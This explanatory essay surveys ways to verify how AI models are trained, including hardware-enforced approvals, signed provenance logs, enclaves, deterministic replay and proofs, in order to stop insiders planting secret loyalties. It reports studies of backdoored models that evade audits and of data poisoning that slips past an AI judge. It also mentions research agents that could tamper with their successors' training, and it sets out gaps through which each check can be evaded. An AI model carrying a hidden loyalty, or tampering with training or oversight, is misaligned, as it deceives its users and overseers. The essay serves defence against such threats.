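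During training, a program adjusts the weights to fit the training data. In later stages, reward rules score the model's answers, and the program makes high-scoring answers more likely. People decide which runs to start and which weights to deploy. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) adds the system prompt, the instructions a developer places before each conversation, because someone who swaps it can trigger a hidden behaviour without changing the weights.

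Apple could freeze the code in its HSMs, but a developer that froze its training program and data could never train a better model. It could still bind itself to a procedure, such as deploying new weights only after named people have approved them and a public log shows where they came from.

### Models with a hidden loyalty

One reason to bind training in this way is to show that a model doesn't secretly serve the people who run the company. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe the danger in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and some refuse. AI systems that could do the work of soldiers and officials would remove that obstacle, and a few insiders could train them to be secretly loyal. The paper's proposed remedies include audits of models, training data and training code, strong security against insiders, and shared access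 to the most capable systems.

*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper for ICML 2026, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without disclosing this to operators, auditors or users. It reports that one deployed frontier model systematically consulted a specific individual's views before answering some politically sensitive questions, though this is far less serious than helping with a coup.

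In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) built the first test models with a narrow loyalty of this kind. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, to encourage extreme acts that would benefit one politician, but only when the user already held extreme views that suited that politician. The models did so in about 70% of the test conversations that met this condition, and almost never in the others.

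Auditors who questioned the models in five different ways found nothing unless they knew which politician to ask about. Even then, no technique exposed the loyalty in more than 17% of attempts. Reading the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger had another AI model rate random samples of 100 conversations. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations it rated most worrying came from the poisoned part. When about 3% was poisoned, one of the top three did. These numbers are small, but they suggest that auditors should see how a developer trained a model, not just question the finished model.

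### Approval by several people

Banerjee and Aarne single out executives as a risk because they can often override security controls and explain unusual access as a business need. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* similarly asks developers to apply strict access rules to everyone who can reach the training pipeline, including executives.

Banerjee and Aarne recommend that several people authorise each change to a dataset and that the data be kept in storage that nobody can overwrite. They also want several people to approve a model before it is deployed, with an independent check that its weights match an approved checkpoint.

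An office procedure for approving training runs lasts only until an administrator with enough authority bypasses it. Hardware could make the procedure binding. A fleet of HSMs whose administrator cards had been destroyed could hold a signing key and sign new weights only after three of five approvers had signed the hashes of the program, data, reward rules and starting weights. The HSMs would only have to count signatures, and the company's servers would refuse to load unsigned weights.

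The approvers' job is much harder. If all five work for the company, they report to the executives they are supposed to restrain. The three organisations that held Apple's cards were in the same position. Outside approvers would need to see confidential data and understand it. Developers also run many small experiments, and people who have to sign every one will soon sign without reading. It would be more practical to require approval only for changing the main dataset and deploying weights, but an insider could then pass off a secret run as an experiment.

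Banerjee and Aarne also list AI agents as possible attackers, since an agent that helps with research could tamper with its successor's training. An approver who leaves the reading to such an agent adds little protection.

### Records that the hardware signs

Approvers and auditors also need to know that the approved run is the one that took place. *Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) describes a system from Intel Labs that records each stage of a model's production. The system runs each stage inside an enclave and hashes every dataset, program and set of weights that enters or leaves it. The enclave signs a record of the inputs, outputs and code that ran. Each record includes the hashes of the earlier records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a finished model back to its original data. The records go into a public log that only accepts additions.

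Atlas added less than 8% to the time taken to fine-tune BERT, a small language model from 2018. (Fine-tuning adapts an existing model with a short extra round of training.) Spoczynski and colleagues call their performance tests preliminary. They assume the log's operator is honest and exclude physical attacks on the hardware. Their enclaves did not cover GPUs or other accelerators.

Newer GPUs fill part of that gap. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains that Nvidia's Blackwell chips can start in a confidential mode that encrypts their connections to the processor and to one another. A remote party checks two attestations, one from the Intel processor and one from the GPU, and the GPU releases its session keys only if both are valid. A developer could run its training program on such machines and publish the attestations with the hashes.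 Those attestations might not be trustworthy, however, because the TEE.fail team passed Nvidia's checks with a forged Intel attestation.

Large training runs use thousands of chips, often of different makes, and many of those chips have no enclave. In *Trusting What You Cannot See*, Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried training a small image model entirely inside a processor's enclave, and it took 31 times as long as normal. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (2026) also describes full-scale training inside an enclave as often impractical. Its design keeps a small trusted program in the enclave, runs the heavy computation on ordinary GPUs, and recalculates random samples of their results.

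Enclaves can also attest to safety tests. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol in which a developer loads its encrypted model into an enclave and an auditor loads an encrypted test. The enclave runs the test and signs a statement that ties the result to hashes of the model and the test. Neither side sees the other's secrets, and users can later check that the model answering them is the one the auditor tested.

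The prototype built by Schnabl and colleagues ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with eight billion parameters. Processing 100,000 tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) cost $5.80 in the enclave, $2.61 on the same number of processor cores without one, and $0.12 on a GPU. They expect GPUs with enclaves to reduce the overhead to perhaps five times. The signed result doesn't cover how the developer trained the model, so a model with a loyalty that the test missed would still have a valid certificate.

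### Replaying the run

A verifier can avoid relying on an enclave during training by repeating the work afterwards. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) introduced the term "proof-of-training-data" for any protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a given set of weights. Under the paper's protocol, the developer commits to its random numbers in advance, so it can't choose convenient ones later. The verifier can also check whether a particular example was in the training data, because a model temporarily does unusually well on examples it has just seen.

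Their method caught every attack then known from earlier work on proofs of training. However, it relies on statistical evidence, and a hidden behaviour may need very little data. Banerjee and Aarne cite research by Anthropic in which 250 malicious documents were enough to plant such a behaviour in models of up to 13 billion parameters. *Training Witnesses* (2026) also offers evidence that a developer did not use certain data. A key part of its method is recording evidence of the model's state at each training step faster than earlier methods did.

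A verifier can't simply train the model again and compare the results. As *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs that start from different random weights produce different but equally valid models. Even runs that start from the same weights can differ, because computers round their results, which makes the order of additions matter. On a machine that keeps three digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and the total rounds to 101. GPUs add millions of numbers in whatever order is fastest, and the small differences grow over a long run.

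Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026) removed these differences completely in *OPEN-1B*. Their company, Gensyn, trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 400 billion tokens, using software that fixes the order of all additions, data and exchanges between machines. An auditor can replay any step on one computer, including an ordinary PC or a Mac, and must get exactly the same bits. Gensyn published the data, the hashes for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps.

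The run took 29.5 days on 48 GPUs. Donaghy and colleagues estimate that training took about five times as long as it would with PyTorch, the standard training software, excluding the time spent hashing the model's state at every step. Their speed measurements imply that it took nearly seven times as long with hashing included. The model also does worse on benchmarks than a similar open model, because at this speed Gensyn could train it on only a tenth as much text.

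There were about 85,000 steps, far too many for one auditor, so Gensyn wants many volunteers to check a few each. If one step was falsified and the volunteers check a random 1% of the steps between them, they have only a 1% chance of finding it. They can be certain of finding it only if they replay every step.

Jin and colleagues accept this sort of uncertainty in return for a lower cost. In their system, a cloud company fine-tunes a private model for a client. It divides the work into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model and a few training steps, and gives the client hashes of the data that pass between blocks. After training, the client picks blocks at random, and an enclave recalculates them. If the company has falsified k blocks and the client checks a fraction π of them, the chance of catching it is about

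1 − (1 − π)ᵏ

One published attack used 1,401 poisoned examples, which would affect at least 22 blocks. Checking 10% of the blocks where data enter the model would catch this attack 90% of the time. If the company needs to falsify only one block, the same check would catch the change 10% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore advise clients to choose which blocks to check only after the company has handed over all its hashes.

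On models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, recording the hashes made training 11 to 36% slower. The 14-billion-parameter model also required storing 179 to 304 gigabytes of data for every 2,048 training examples. At that rate, a fine-tuning set as large as Lamerton and Roger's 60,000 conversations would require five to nine terabytes.

Exact replay also adds much less overhead to fine-tuning than Gensyn's figures suggest. *ReplayAudit* (2026) reproduced, bit for bit, all 2,100 steps it tested on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters, and each step took about 9 to 11% longer. In one trial, an attacker faked one of 20 units of work, and a public source of random numbers chose three units for checking. The fake was among them, but such a draw would include it only 15% of the time.

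A zero-knowledge proof could in principle replace both the enclave and the replay. It lets a verifier confirm that a calculation is correct without seeing the secret data behind it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) applies such proofs to adapters, which are small add-ons that developers can train while leaving the main weights unchanged. A laptop can check the final proof in about a fifth of a second, but producing it takes 17 to 31 seconds for each training step of 2,048 tokens. By comparison, one step of Gensyn's run covered 4.7 million tokens and changed the whole model.

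*zkLLMPoT* (2026) can handle models of up to 13 billion parameters, with a proving time of 131 seconds for the largest, because it leaves out the calculations that change the weights. Its proofs therefore show how a fixed set of weights performs on an auditor's examples, but not how they were trained. *OVIG* (2026) describes current proof systems as still too resource-intensive and difficult for routine training of large models, and uses replay instead.

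### One undisclosed run

Suppose a company publishes hashes of its training program and data, trains a model and starts selling access to it. An executive then wants one secret fine-tuning run on a few thousand extra conversations, so that the model favours the executive's interests. The run could take place on the company's bound servers or on other computers. An executive who planned ahead could avoid the extra run by adding the conversations to the dataset secretly before the company publishes its hash.

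| Mechanism | Extra run on the bound servers | Extra run on other computers | Conversations already in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published hashes of program and data | Misses it | Misses it | Misses them |
| Approvals that hardware enforces | Prevents it, unless enough approvers agree | Misses it | Misses them, unless an approver notices |
| Signed public log | Reveals it | Reveals it only if somebody asks for the new weights' record | Misses them, but identifies the dataset for a later investigation |
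| Full replay of the declared run | Reveals it | Reveals it | Misses them |
| Servers that load only approved weights | Prevents use of the new weights | Prevents their use on those servers | Misses them |

The published hashes cannot reveal what the company does next. They identify one program and one dataset, and they remain correct because the company did use both. If it had also published a hash of the finished weights, and its servers attested to the weights they had loaded, customers could see that the model had changed. Banerjee and Aarne recommend regular checks of this kind against what they call model swap attacks. They consider it much harder to check a model during training, when the weights change constantly and there is no fixed hash to compare them with.

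Replaying the declared training run exposes an undeclared extra run only if the auditor knows which weights the company is serving. If the replay produces different weights, the auditor can tell that something else happened, but not what.

Servers that load only approved weights protect the company's customers, because an executive who wants to influence millions of them with an altered model has to get past those servers. The servers don't stop the executive from using that model privately on another machine as a loyal assistant inside the company, for instance to write software that the company will later install.

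### The same inputs and an unexpected lesson

Every mechanism in the table can miss conversations that were in the dataset from the start. A hash proves that the company used a particular file, and a replay proves that training on that file produced these weights, but neither shows what the model learned from it. Donaghy and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't remove biases from a model.

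Somebody therefore has to read the training data, but there is far too much of it to read. Banerjee and Aarne give an example with 100 trillion tokens of training text and a filter that removes 99.9% of malicious text. An attacker would have to plant about 287 million tokens, only 0.00029% of the text, to get enough past the filter. Fine-tuning data is easier to inspect because there is far less of it, but Banerjee and Aarne think developers probably check it less carefully.

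Reading the training data may not be enough to catch poisoned examples. In an attack called Phantom Transfer, an AI judge failed to filter them out even after researchers had told it exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour to look for. Lamerton and Roger's poisoned conversations were easy to spot because they were openly extreme, and the two warn that subtler data might get past a monitor. A signed record of the data is still useful, because once somebody notices the model misbehaving, investigators can search exactly what it learned from, and the company can't quietly replace the file.

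### Training again somewhere else

Apple never had its users' backup keys in readable form, so it can't recreate them on another machine. But an AI developer knows its methods and has its data, so it can rerun the same program on computers outside the bound system, change whatever it likes and leave no trace in the log.

How serious this is depends on what the insider starts with. Training a large model from scratch takes many chips for weeks or months, and a run that size is hard to hide from colleagues, suppliers and the electricity company. Fine-tuning an existing model takes far less. Lamerton and Roger installed their loyalty by training only small adapters, on models of up to 32 billion parameters. If a developer binds its training but leaves copies of its weights on ordinary servers, an insider could still fine-tune those copies, which is the easier method.

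Locking up the finished weights would close that route if no copy had escaped, forcing an insider to start from scratch. Locked weights and bound training therefore work better together than either does alone. An insider might still partly succeed by training another model to imitate the bound model's answers. Preventing that would require supervising every powerful chip the developer can use, as the FlexHEG proposal would, including rented ones.

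### Weights that resist fine-tuning

Some researchers are trying to build the restriction into the weights, so that further training doesn't easily change what a model will do. They focus mostly on published models, whose developers can't control what others do with the weights. If it worked, the protection would still apply when the weights were copied to computers outside any bound system.

*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) defines resistance as the number of training steps an attacker needs to bring the model's average error on the attacker's examples below a chosen threshold. For a perfectly resistant model, this number is infinite. As the title indicates, deleting a model's knowledge of a subject doesn't guarantee a high number.

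So far the defences have performed poorly. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) reports that small variations in the attack can defeat TAR and SEAM, two prominent defences. Earlier results were hard to compare because each group chose its own attacks and measures, so *TamperBench* (2026) tested 21 published models, some with added defences, against the same nine kinds of tampering.

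*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that even if a model resists thousands of training steps, an attack of that length may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. In November 2026, *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) still described tamper resistance as a central unsolved problem and said that existing safeguards typically fail across the range of possible changes.

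Better defences would still do little to bind the developer, because it has the checkpoint from before it added the resistance and can start from there. The defences also mostly try to block particular dangerous abilities, whereas a model may need only ordinary conversation and persuasion to act on a loyalty. Weights that resisted a new loyalty would probably have to resist almost any change, including corrections the developer needs to make after release. Resistant weights could still slow down a thief, or an employee who had copied only the final version.
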